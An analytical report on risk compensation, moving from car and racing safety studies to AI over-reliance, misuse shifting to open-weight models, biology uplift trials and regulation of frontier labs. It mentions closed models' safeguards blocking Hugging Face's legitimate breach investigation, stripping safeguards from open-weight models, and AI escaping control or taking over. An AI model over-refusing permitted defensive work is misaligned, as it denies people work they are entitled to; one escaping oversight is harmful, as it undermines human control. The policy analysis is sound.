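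Some of the evidence that ordinary drivers compensate strongly for safer cars comes from airbags and antilock brakes. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State between 1992 and 1996, including 271 who switched to a car with an airbag and 270 who switched to one with antilock brakes. Engineers had expected early airbags to reduce the chance of injury by 20%. The study found no significant effect of either device on collisions or injuries, and concluded that drivers had probably traded the extra safety for faster trips.

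But they had no data on speed, and only 16 of the accidents in their sample caused an evident injury or worse. A study with so few serious accidents could easily miss a 20% reduction. The result is consistent with full compensation, but also with a device that helped and too little data to show it.

### Racing drivers and airline passengers

Car racing gives researchers cleaner data. Sobel and Nesbit studied NASCAR, the American stock car racing organisation, in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (2007). Sobel explains in Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007) that they could compare the same drivers on the same tracks in the same weather as the cars became safer.

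Sobel and Nesbit found that a 10% improvement in safety led NASCAR drivers to drive about 2% more recklessly, according to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015). If injuries per accident fall by 10% and accidents rise by 2%, total injuries still fall by about 8%. Accidents would have to rise by about 11% to cancel the improvement. Sobel and Nesbit also found that injuries fell overall. Sex, Drugs and Economics (2014), an economics blog, describes Andrew Maness's later study of 662 races from 1994 to 2013, which found that a 10% improvement in safety increased recklessness by up to 3.8%.

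These averages don't show how the risk shifts between people. Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, found that a major NASCAR safety rule led to more accidents on the track and put spectators and pit crews in greater danger. A driver with better protection can be safer overall even if he crashes more often, but a mechanic beside the track is exposed to the extra crashes without any added protection.

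Formula One drivers compensated even more. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior* estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average.

Racing drivers have more to gain from taking risks than ordinary drivers do. A commuter who drives 5% faster saves about a minute on a 20-minute trip. In a race, going a little faster can greatly improve a driver's chance of winning, according to *Notes on risk compensation*. An ordinary driver is already close to the performance limit. This explanation fits the pattern, but none of the studies tests it directly. Compensation may also be easier to detect on a racetrack, where researchers can count every accident and conditions vary less.

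In aviation, the main response to greater safety was more flights. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further improvements made each flight much safer, because an airline gains little from careless flying and loses a great deal in a crash. Passengers don't control how the plane is flown, so they can respond to safer planes only by flying more often.

### Driver assistance

Driver-assistance systems are closer to AI assistants than seat belts are, because they take over part of the task. Some intervene only in an emergency. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, found that automatic braking combined with a collision warning halves rear-end crashes, while the warning alone reduces them by 27%. IIHS's *Advanced driver assistance* also reports that automatic braking with pedestrian detection reduces pedestrian crashes by 27%.

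In *AI at the Wheel*, Maheshri, Winston and Wu (2026) studied driver assistance features using nine years of data on every registered car and every recorded accident in Texas. Manufacturers had added the features to some versions of a model before others, so the researchers could compare otherwise identical cars with and without them. The features reduced the risk of any accident by 11% to 14%. This estimate includes the effect of any change in how people drove, so even if drivers became less careful, that did not cancel the benefit.

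That figure could be consistent with IIHS's larger ones, since automatic braking mainly prevents certain kinds of crash. For example, if rear-end crashes were a quarter of all crashes, halving them would reduce the total by 12.5%.

Partial automation is different because it steers and controls speed for long stretches while the driver is supposed to keep watching the road. Ian Reagan, who led a study of such systems, said that investigators had named driver disengagement as a major factor in every fatal partial-automation crash his team had seen (Streetsblog USA, 2020). He wanted better ways of checking that drivers were looking at the road, so that they would not develop a false sense of security over time.

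These investigations show that inattention can be fatal, but they don't show that partial automation makes driving more dangerous, because each begins with a fatal crash and leaves out the crashes that the automation prevented. Still, drivers may compensate more for partial automation than for emergency braking, since a car that steers itself gives them a chance to read a message, while a brake that operates only just before a collision doesn't free them to do anything else.

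### Justified trust and carelessness

A person who reviews an AI system's work is in a similar position to the driver of a partly automated car. When the system makes fewer mistakes, checking every answer becomes less worthwhile. Trust is justified if the user has a realistic idea of how often the system fails and stops checking only where a check isn't worth the effort. It is careless to stop where checking is still worthwhile.

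More errors can get through when users trust a system, even if their trust is justified. In an invented example, each check costs the user $1 in time and catches 90% of errors. Each error that gets through costs the user $20 and other people $100.

| Assistant | User checks answers | Errors that get through | Cost to the user per answer | Cost to others per answer | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
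| Wrong 10% of the time | Yes | 1% | $1.20 | $1.00 | $2.20 |
| Wrong 10% of the time | No | 10% | $2.00 | $10.00 | $12.00 |
| Wrong 2% of the time | Yes | 0.2% | $1.04 | $0.20 | $1.24 |
| Wrong 2% of the time | No | 2% | $0.40 | $2.00 | $2.40 |

The user does best to check every answer from the old assistant but none from the new one. The new assistant's error rate is four fifths lower, yet twice as many errors get through because the user no longer checks. The user saves 80 cents per answer, but the cost to other people doubles, and the total cost rises by 20 cents per answer.

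If an error in some other task would cost the same user $1,000, checking an answer from the new assistant would save $18 on average. A user who skipped that check out of habit would be careless. But a low rate of checking doesn't prove over-reliance, because users may be skipping only low-stakes checks. To test for over-reliance, a company could plant known errors in the work that people review. If reviewers miss as large a share of the errors in large payments as in draft emails, they aren't adjusting their attention to the stakes.

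AI agents carry out tasks on their own, so users can delegate longer stretches of work to them. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 1% of its actions and its user reviews the work after every ten. The chance of at least one serious mistake between reviews is about 10%. Now suppose a better agent makes such a mistake in 0.2% of its actions, so the user lets it take 100 actions before reviewing its work. The chance rises to about 18%, even though each action is one-fifth as likely to be a serious mistake.

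The second agent is safer if harm is measured per action, but more dangerous if it is measured per session. It makes far fewer mistakes for the same amount of work, but if an early mistake can spread through everything that follows, the longer gap between reviews matters more than the lower error rate suggests. Letting an agent run longer is easier to justify when its user can undo its actions, such as edits to a document that keeps its old versions, than when it sends money or messages to other people.

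### What carries over from cars

The main lesson from cars is that people respond most when extra risk gets them something they want, and this should hold for AI too. A user who saves hours by leaving an agent alone has a stronger reason to do so than one who saves seconds, much as a racing driver gains more from speed than a commuter. A background filter that saves the user no effort should cause less compensation, like an emergency brake.

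A driver who crashes is usually in the car, whereas an AI user may not be the person harmed by a false medical claim or a leaked file. Users who bear none of the harm have less reason to be careful in the first place, so a safeguard that reduces the danger should change their behaviour less.

A safeguard that protects mainly the user is more worrying. Traynor (1994), in *The Effects of Varying Safety Conditions on the External Costs of Driving*, found support for the idea that safer driving conditions reduce drivers' own accident costs more than the costs they impose on others. Similarly, a user might give an AI agent more freedom because automatic backups can restore a deleted folder, but backups can't recall a confidential email the agent sends to a stranger.

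Users also respond to the danger they perceive, which may not match the actual danger. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967, insurance claims fell by 40% for six weeks and then returned to normal, according to Building Speed. Deaths were back at their earlier level within two years. Swedes probably drove more carefully while the new arrangement felt dangerous, though some may have driven less.

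People who use an AI system many times a day can notice some changes much faster than drivers can. If an assistant's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, a user who checks 50 answers will find about one error instead of five. Changes in rare failures are much harder to notice. At the incident rates in the first example, someone who uses a system 1,000 times a year has a 9.5% chance of an incident that year before the improvement and a 2% chance after it. At least nine in ten users would have no incident in either case, so they can learn almost nothing from their own experience about whether the system has become safer.

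Users are likely to judge a system by its common, visible mistakes. If a developer removes most of those but leaves a severe error that occurs in one answer in 10,000, users may stop checking. If they had been checking every answer and catching 90% of the severe errors, the rate of serious harm would rise from one answer in 100,000 to one in 10,000, even though the assistant had improved in every way they could see. But if a developer makes the severe error rarer and users don't notice, they keep checking as before and get the full benefit of the improvement.

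People can learn from a severe failure they were not involved in, but the lesson may fade. No driver had died in NASCAR's top three series since 2001, and by 2015 only eight full-time drivers in a field of more than 40 had been racing when drivers were still being killed, according to Building Speed. Building Speed raised the concern that the others would take crashing too lightly, although the count doesn't show that they drove differently. The population of AI users changes faster than a field of racing drivers, and a new user may never have heard of a failure that made earlier users careful.

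## Whether safeguards reduce misuse or move it elsewhere

A safer system can help careless users even if they watch it less closely, because they don't want an accident. Misusers intend harm, so they look for a way around a safeguard, and if one company's system won't help them, they can try another's.

The total risk of accidents depends on the average safety of all the systems in use. If ten equally popular systems cause equally many accidents and nine of them become perfectly safe, accidents fall by 90%. But misusers can all move to the tenth system if it is capable enough for their purposes. Much of the risk of misuse therefore depends on the least protected system that is capable enough, and a safeguard's success rate in tests can greatly overstate how much harm it prevents.

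### How much misuse moves

Suppose that misusers make 100 attempts to cause harm with a system and would succeed every time without a safeguard. A new safeguard stops 90 of them. If 60% of those then succeed with another model, they add 54 successes to the 10 that got through. The total falls from 100 to 64, so the safeguard reduces misuse by 36%, not 90%. In general,

reduction in misuse = share stopped × (1 − share of those that succeed elsewhere)

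If the safeguard stopped 99 attempts instead of 90, a tenth as many would get through, but misuse would fall by about 40% instead of 36%. If it still stopped 90 but only 30% of those succeeded elsewhere, misuse would fall by 63%.

To succeed elsewhere, a misuser must be willing to switch, must find a capable enough model, and must get past any safeguards on it. The 60% could mean, for example, that 80% of misusers switch and 75% of those succeed. The table shows how the result depends on the number of alternatives and how hard it is to switch. It assumes that every model is capable enough and that each safeguard independently stops 90% of attempts.

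| Alternatives to the first system | Successes if everyone keeps trying | Successes if half give up after each failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| One with an equally good safeguard | 19 | 15 |
| Three with equally good safeguards | 34 | 17 |
| Nine with equally good safeguards | 65 | 18 |
| One with no safeguard | 100 | 55 |

If switching is enough trouble that half the misusers give up each time, adding more protected systems makes little difference. A single unprotected system does more damage than nine protected ones in both columns. The table overstates the effect of protected alternatives if people who can't get past one safeguard usually can't get past the others.

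A developer acting alone may therefore prevent very little misuse. If two capable systems lack safeguards and every misuser is willing to switch, protecting only one prevents nothing, while protecting both cuts successful misuse attempts from 100 to 19.

Counting successes leaves out how much harm each one does. If the 54 misusers who succeed elsewhere each do half as much damage because they have to use a weaker model, total harm falls by 63% instead of 36%.

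But switching can also hide misuse. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic could ban and report the accounts because it oversees the system Claude runs on, but no company can monitor how someone uses a model on their own computer.

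### How soon a capable alternative appears

The share of misusers who succeed elsewhere changes as other models catch up. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how falling costs spread a capability. In their model,

performance = f(g(investment))

where g is the amount of computation that the investment buys and f is the performance that algorithms get out of that computation. Both improve over time, with two effects. A given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more people can train a model that reaches it (the access effect). A given investment also buys more performance (the performance effect), so the largest investors usually stay ahead and discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones.

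Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that AI chip performance per dollar doubled about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the computation needed to train such a classifier every nine months. Together, these rates halve the cost about every six and a half months. If they also applied to a language model that cost $100 million to train, training an equally good one would cost $1 million after a little over three and a half years.

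Misusers don't have to wait that long if someone else trains the model and publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can download, run and modify such an open-weight model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single capability score. In May 2026, it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. Its October 2025 estimate was three months and about 7 points.

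One comparison in Epoch AI's data shows both the short lag and the fall in computation needed. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148. Less than six months earlier, GPT-5 had scored 150. Epoch estimates that training GPT-5 took about 11 times as much computation as training Kimi K2.5, though it labels its computation figure for GPT-5 speculative.

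The lag seems to be longer for cyberattacks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compares two leading open-weight models with earlier closed ones. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as one released five months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

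It isn't clear that the gap is still shrinking. In April 2026, two closed models made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will match them. The Decoder reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 in a later joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, but was far behind the leading American models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber capability. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so the difference between their figures may not mean that the gap has widened.

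Price does little to discourage switching to open-weight models. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, a long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, compared with $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. The open-weight models' safeguards barely interfered with the tests. Some misusers may lack the skill to run a large model themselves, but this obstacle is shrinking. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match the best closed models within a year.

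### What a delay is worth

While only one well-protected system has a dangerous capability, its safeguard works almost as well as tests suggest. Pilz and colleagues describe a critical period between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious users, during which society can prepare.

For example, suppose a new model can exploit a type of software flaw that takes eight months to repair everywhere. Attackers make 20 attempts a month. Without a safeguard, every attempt succeeds until the repairs are complete, and every attempt fails afterwards. If repairs start immediately, there are 160 successful attacks. Suppose instead that a safeguard stops 90% of attempts for five months, after which an open-weight model with no safeguard can exploit the flaw too. If repairs start immediately, there are 10 successful attacks in the first five months and 60 in the next three, or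 70 in total.

If defenders start repairs only when the open-weight model appears, there are 10 successful attacks before it and 160 after it. The total of 170 is 10 more than without any safeguard, because the safeguard postponed the attacks and the defenders postponed the repairs by as long. If repairs start immediately, a longer lag reduces the number of successful attacks, from 88 with a four-month lag to 34 with a seven-month lag.

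Some evidence suggests that defenders use the time. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported a spike in disclosed software vulnerabilities after Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch took this as a sign that AI was finding flaws in large numbers. But a disclosed flaw remains dangerous until users install the fix, and publishing the fix can help attackers. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders therefore need to deliver fixes sooner after publishing them, as well as find flaws sooner.

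Safeguards can also hinder defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to investigate with closed models, but the models' safeguards misclassified the work as an attack, according to CBS News. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models.

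Equal access to a model doesn't help attackers and defenders equally if one side can act faster. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions more. Both may be right about different defenders. A company with its own security team can adapt a model quickly, while a hospital depends on its suppliers and can't take equipment offline every time a patch comes out.

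A delay may help defenders less in biology. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Where attackers have such an advantage, defenders can't rely on having the better model and have to use the delay to build other protections.

### Whether current models are capable enough

A safeguard prevents misuse only if the model would otherwise have helped the misuser. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of whether models give such help in biology, a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks resembling the steps for producing a virus. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the best language models of mid-2025,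 with safety classifiers switched off, while the other 76 could use only the internet.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), so the trial found no significant benefit. But so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned it assuming that 40% would succeed with AI and 19% without it. At the success rate they observed without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

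Other results point to a modest benefit. On the task of growing cells, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI also got further on average, with more of them completing 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in an analysis planned after the trial, and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

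These estimates also imply a limit on how much a safeguard could have achieved. If AI multiplies success by 1.4, taking it away from every misuser would prevent about 30% of successes on such a task. At the upper end of the interval, doing so would prevent 62%. At the lower end, AI makes people less successful, so taking it away would help misusers. A safeguard would achieve less if misusers could switch to another model.

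Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), with other researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reanalysed the trial in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They read participants' conversations and notebooks and found that the models, which have since improved, had often given wrong advice on work that required no manual skill. On one task, the original analysis implied that 56 people in the AI group had reached the practical stage with a workable plan, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded. A lack of laboratory skill was therefore a smaller obstacle than it had seemed, although the people who found a workable plan may also have been the most able.

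Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial could find a larger benefit. Hong and colleagues also cautioned against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. But better answers don't guarantee that novices will do better. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models outperform experts with PhDs on questions about solving lab problems, yet the models in the trial also did very well on biology benchmarks. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

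According to *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center, developers now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern in their reports on new models. OpenAI's judgement that Astra had reached its Critical level for cyberattacks rests on working exploits, much more direct evidence than exists for biology.

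In biology, the newest models have not clearly made another large gain in capability. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found the model highly capable, but its results compared with earlier models were mixed. With OpenAI's full safeguards, the model refused all of SecureBio's requests on one dangerous task. An early version without the separate classifiers rarely refused, and OpenAI corrected this after SecureBio reported it. Like other refusal tests, this one doesn't measure how much harm the safeguards prevent.

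### Safeguards for open-weight models

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair a faulty safeguard or withdraw the model. AISI notes that the developer of an open-weight model permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. It can still train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but people with the weights can often undo this training easily. Steph Guerra, who leads AI and biotechnology research at the policy research organisation RAND, says in its *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that her team found removing the safeguards on several capable open-weight models "pretty trivial and low-cost".

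Researchers are working on safeguards that survive such tampering. Guerra considers them the ideal solution but doubts that anyone knows whether they are achievable. Even a partly resistant safeguard could help if removing it took enough money and skill to deter some misusers. But one person who removes it can share the modified copy, and others can then use it without repeating the work.

An open-weight developer therefore has to find dangerous capabilities before release. AISI recommends combining measures in training, safeguards, auditing and access, and says that no current approach guarantees safety. A developer could also keep a model's weights private until defenders have had time to prepare. Pilz and colleagues suggest giving the weights only to responsible researchers, which would still allow outsiders to examine the model.

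Whether a developer publishes a model also affects how much other companies' safeguards reduce total misuse. In the example with 100 attempts, suppose a capable new open-weight model raises the share of stopped misusers who succeed elsewhere from 60% to 90%. Total successes rise from 64 to 91, so the closed developer's safeguard now reduces misuse by only 9%, though it still stops 90 attempts. If developers instead withheld enough capable models to lower the share to 20%, total successes would fall to 28.

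### Access for vetted users

A developer can also offer a dangerous capability only to people it has checked, as OpenAI did with Astra's most advanced cyber functions. This lets biologists and security researchers do work that a classifier would block for the general public. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes a British AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind plans to give the lab trusted access to its most capable models.

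Vetting has its own trade-off between safety and performance. Suppose a million people apply for access and 100 of them are misusers. A check that rejects 95% of misusers and 5% of everyone else would admit five misusers and turn away about 50,000 legitimate users. A stricter check might keep out the last five, but it would probably turn away many more legitimate users. Those five could also do more harm than they could with the ordinary version, because vetted users get a version with fewer safeguards.

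Vetted access prevents misuse only while unvetted people can't get a similar model. If an open-weight model catches up after six months, misusers can use that model without being vetted. The developer can then open its own model more widely without adding much to what misusers can do, though its model might still be easier to use. Thieves could end the protection sooner by stealing the weights, a risk Pilz and colleagues mention.

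### Barriers outside the model

Some protections work whichever model someone chooses to misuse. Someone planning a biological attack still has to obtain materials, make the agent and release it, and RAND recommends obstacles at every stage. Besides controlling access to information, its strategy includes screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, detecting misuse early, responding to an attack, and identifying who carried it out. The United States has introduced new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a Science report listed by Homeland Security Newswire.

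In the example with 100 attempts, 64 succeed after misusers have switched models. A check on materials that stops half of these would lower the total to 32, because it applies equally to people who used the protected model and people who went elsewhere. Improving the AI safeguard from 90% to 99% would lower the total only to about 60. The materials check also depends on how many suppliers take part, because attackers could look for a less careful one. Cyberattacks don't require such materials, so defenders rely more on fixing flaws before attackers can use them.

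## Which rules turn a better trade-off into lower risk

A safeguard lowers risk only if developers use it, and they seem more likely to use one that reduces usefulness less. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research examines when that is true in *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. In his terms, someone who wants safer AI can either improve safety methods, which shifts the trade-off curve outward, or increase a developer's safety budget, the amount of usefulness the developer will give up for safety.

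### When developers adopt cheaper safeguards

Shlegeris describes two kinds of developer that respond well when safety measures sacrifice less performance. One is a rushed but reasonable developer, which shares the safety researcher's values and beliefs but has to hurry, perhaps because a competitor is a year behind and it would be disastrous if that competitor caught up. This developer adopts the measures that reduce risk most for the performance they sacrifice. It may use part of an improvement to go faster, but a researcher with the same aims would do the same.

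The other developer cares less about the risk but makes concessions, up to some overall limit, to people who care more, such as valued employees who might threaten to quit. The employees choose what to ask for, so they pick the measures that provide the most safety for what the company gives up. Suppose the company will give up 10% of its computing power, and monitoring all its internal AI use would take 20%. It can monitor half. If a new method halves the computing power needed, the company can monitor everything, and the whole improvement goes into safety. If the new method also reassured the employees and they settled for a smaller concession, some of the improvement would go into performance instead.

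Cheaper safety methods may not reduce risk when the pressure on companies comes from people who judge safety differently. A company trying to satisfy its critics adopts the measures that satisfy them most for the cost, even if those measures prevent little harm. Outside risk assessors have to focus on arguments that their audience will accept. Legislators who require specific safeguards have to choose them in advance and deal with company lobbying, and they prefer safeguards that outsiders can verify. So even if researchers halved the cost of the best safeguard, companies could still use a worse one that is easier to explain.

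In such cases, Shlegeris would judge a proposal by its political feasibility, which depends partly on how much it burdens the company, but also on who likes it and how easily others can check compliance. He also favours methods that work even when a company isn't sincerely trying to make them work. He thinks these cases may be more important than the simpler ones, and he has become more interested in getting companies to give up more performance for safety.

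One reader replied that a larger safety budget is not always better for someone who also values usefulness. Suppose a developer is useful because it stays ahead of a careless rival. A safety measure might reduce the chance of a catastrophe from the developer's own AI by one percentage point, but cause a delay that raises the chance of one from the rival's AI by two points, making a catastrophe more likely overall. A perfectly reasonable developer would already have the right budget, so only better methods could help. The reader still saw a case for larger budgets now, because companies' own systems create too much risk compared with the risk the companies avert. That could change if developers kept people in charge of some work for longer than the danger justified.

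### Caps, safety requirements and liability

Once developers have adopted a better method, a rule can affect how much of the improvement they use for performance. Trammell doesn't compare rules in *Notes on risk compensation*, so the calculation below adds three to his exponential model. The developer has k = 1, and safety work raises S from 4 to 8.

A performance cap of 3 works like the performance limit in the earlier example, so safety is exp(−3/S). A safety requirement of 90% lets the developer raise performance until safety falls to 90%, at C = −S × ln(0.9), or about 0.105 × S. Under the liability rule, the developer loses one unit of value if its system causes the catastrophe. This has the same effect as raising k from 1 to 2, so the developer chooses C = S − 2.

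| Rule | Performance, S = 4 | Safety, S = 4 | Performance, S = 8 | Safety, S = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 47% | 7 | 42% |
| Performance cap of 3 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 69% |
| Required safety of 90% | 0.42 | 90% | 0.84 | 90% |
| Liability of 1 unit | 2 | 61% | 6 | 47% |

Only the cap turns the safety work into higher safety, and it does so because the developer has already reached it. If S rises from 2 to 4 instead, the developer increases its performance from 1 to 3 and safety falls from 61% to 47%, just as it would without a rule.

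The requirement makes the developer much safer than the other rules do, but further safety work then doubles its performance without making it safer. The requirement also limits the risk from each developer, not the total. If two developers each meet the 90% standard and either can independently cause the disaster, the chance of avoiding it is 81%. With five developers, it is 59%. To hold total risk steady, a regulator would have to tighten the standard as more companies entered the market.

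Liability makes the developer safer at each level of safety work, but safety still falls as S rises. To keep safety at 61%, the liability would have to grow from one unit to three, because a fixed penalty matters less as the technology becomes more valuable. Real liability is also limited, because a company can't pay more than it owns and nobody would be left to collect after an existential catastrophe.

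The rules also require different measurements. A cap fails if regulators underestimate performance. If a system they rate at 3 actually performs at 6, safety at S = 8 is 47% instead of 69%. A requirement fails if they overestimate safety. If they think S is 8 when it is still 4, a developer that appears 90% safe is only 81% safe. Liability requires neither measurement in advance, but a court would have to establish afterwards who caused the harm.

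A realistic limit on the risk of AI takeover would encourage developers to find the most efficient ways to reduce that risk, but Shlegeris doubts that governments will ever enforce one. He expects companies to impose risks of perhaps 10% or 20% a year, which regulators would find intolerable if they believed the figures. He will almost surely doubt any official company assessment that puts the risk below a legal threshold.

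### What company frameworks require

Companies' frameworks mostly resemble safety requirements. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from 2023, OpenAI scored the risk that remained after safeguards. It could deploy only models that scored "medium" or below, and develop further only those that scored "high" or below. Better safeguards lowered a model's score, so they could allow OpenAI to deploy a more capable model.

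The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Before OpenAI releases a High model, the model's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The Critical level is therefore a cap only until OpenAI sets that standard and meets it.

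OpenAI has since released models at that level. It released Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6 Cyber in November, the latter to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The company said GPT-6 Cyber had helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, including 588 that were previously unknown. It planned to offer the model within weeks to every approved customer of its programme for advanced security work. These releases are compatible with either a strict or a lax safety requirement.

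The framework's wording makes it hard to tell which of these it is. A critic argues in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that "sufficiently minimize" has almost no content, because it would describe the right safeguards at any level of danger. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) reaches the conclusion in its title. OpenAI also judges its own compliance. A group of its leaders recommends safeguards, and senior management can reject the recommendation, though a board committee oversees the decision.

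According to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), OpenAI may also lower the standard if a rival releases a high-risk system. The argument is that strict safeguards prevent less harm when a similar system is available without them. But this policy also means that one careless company could weaken the rules for more careful ones.

These commitments still take computing power and time. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. By November, a model needed a safety review to move from research to internal use, and another to move from there to outside customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the new requirements slow releases. The company also wants safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Its *Towards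 safety cases for frontier AI training* describes the ideal as a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but says AI developers can't yet make one as rigorous.

Anthropic loosened its main commitment in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A reasonable developer in a hurry might choose the same policy, since pausing alone could let a less careful company take the lead. But the policy is weakest when companies are closely matched, which is when teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model take the most risk.

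The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and tampering. As adopted, the law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training takes more than 10^25 operations. Developers may exceed that figure if they meet these duties, and the law doesn't specify how low the remaining risk must be.

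### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. The accord is voluntary, though Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes a passage saying it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

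The accord sets no performance cap, no required level of safety and no penalties. Auditors assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", which even a weak control may do. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies share no testing method or government-appointed auditor, so an audit at one company may be much stricter than at another. But the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could narrow these differences.

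In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race. Each lab can still spend as much computing power as it likes on capability research, and still gains as much from getting ahead. Writing the accord's controls into law would make them binding but leave each lab free to choose its speed.

Audits could lower risk if they led labs to do more safety research, though the labs in Gan's model would cancel part of the gain by racing faster. The model doesn't measure how well the monitoring itself works, so it could understate the benefit of audits that find and fix serious faults.

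The model also leaves out what labs might learn about each other from audits. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, outside evaluators can allow a slower pace by revealing secret progress sooner. The accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, so it would have this effect only if they chose to.

A rule that did limit speed could conflict with competition law, because rivals would be agreeing to hold back their products. Gan notes that under US guidance, qualifying research ventures and joint standard-setting are judged case by case, and suggests treating standards for safety and research speed differently from agreements on prices or output. Even the meetings planned under the accord may raise antitrust concerns. A law that set the pace for everyone would not require competitors to agree.

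### Caps that rise with safety

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, which would loosen as confidence in safety methods grew, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Companies would also have to show that their safeguards were adequate before a model passed each set level of capability. Altman and Brockman argued that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if people could no longer understand it.

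In the exponential model, a developer at a cap is safer after an improvement only if the cap rises by a smaller proportion than S. With a cap of 3 and S = 4, safety is 47%. If S doubles and the cap doubles to 6, safety stays at 47%. If the cap rises only to 4.5, safety rises to 57% and society also gets 50% more performance.

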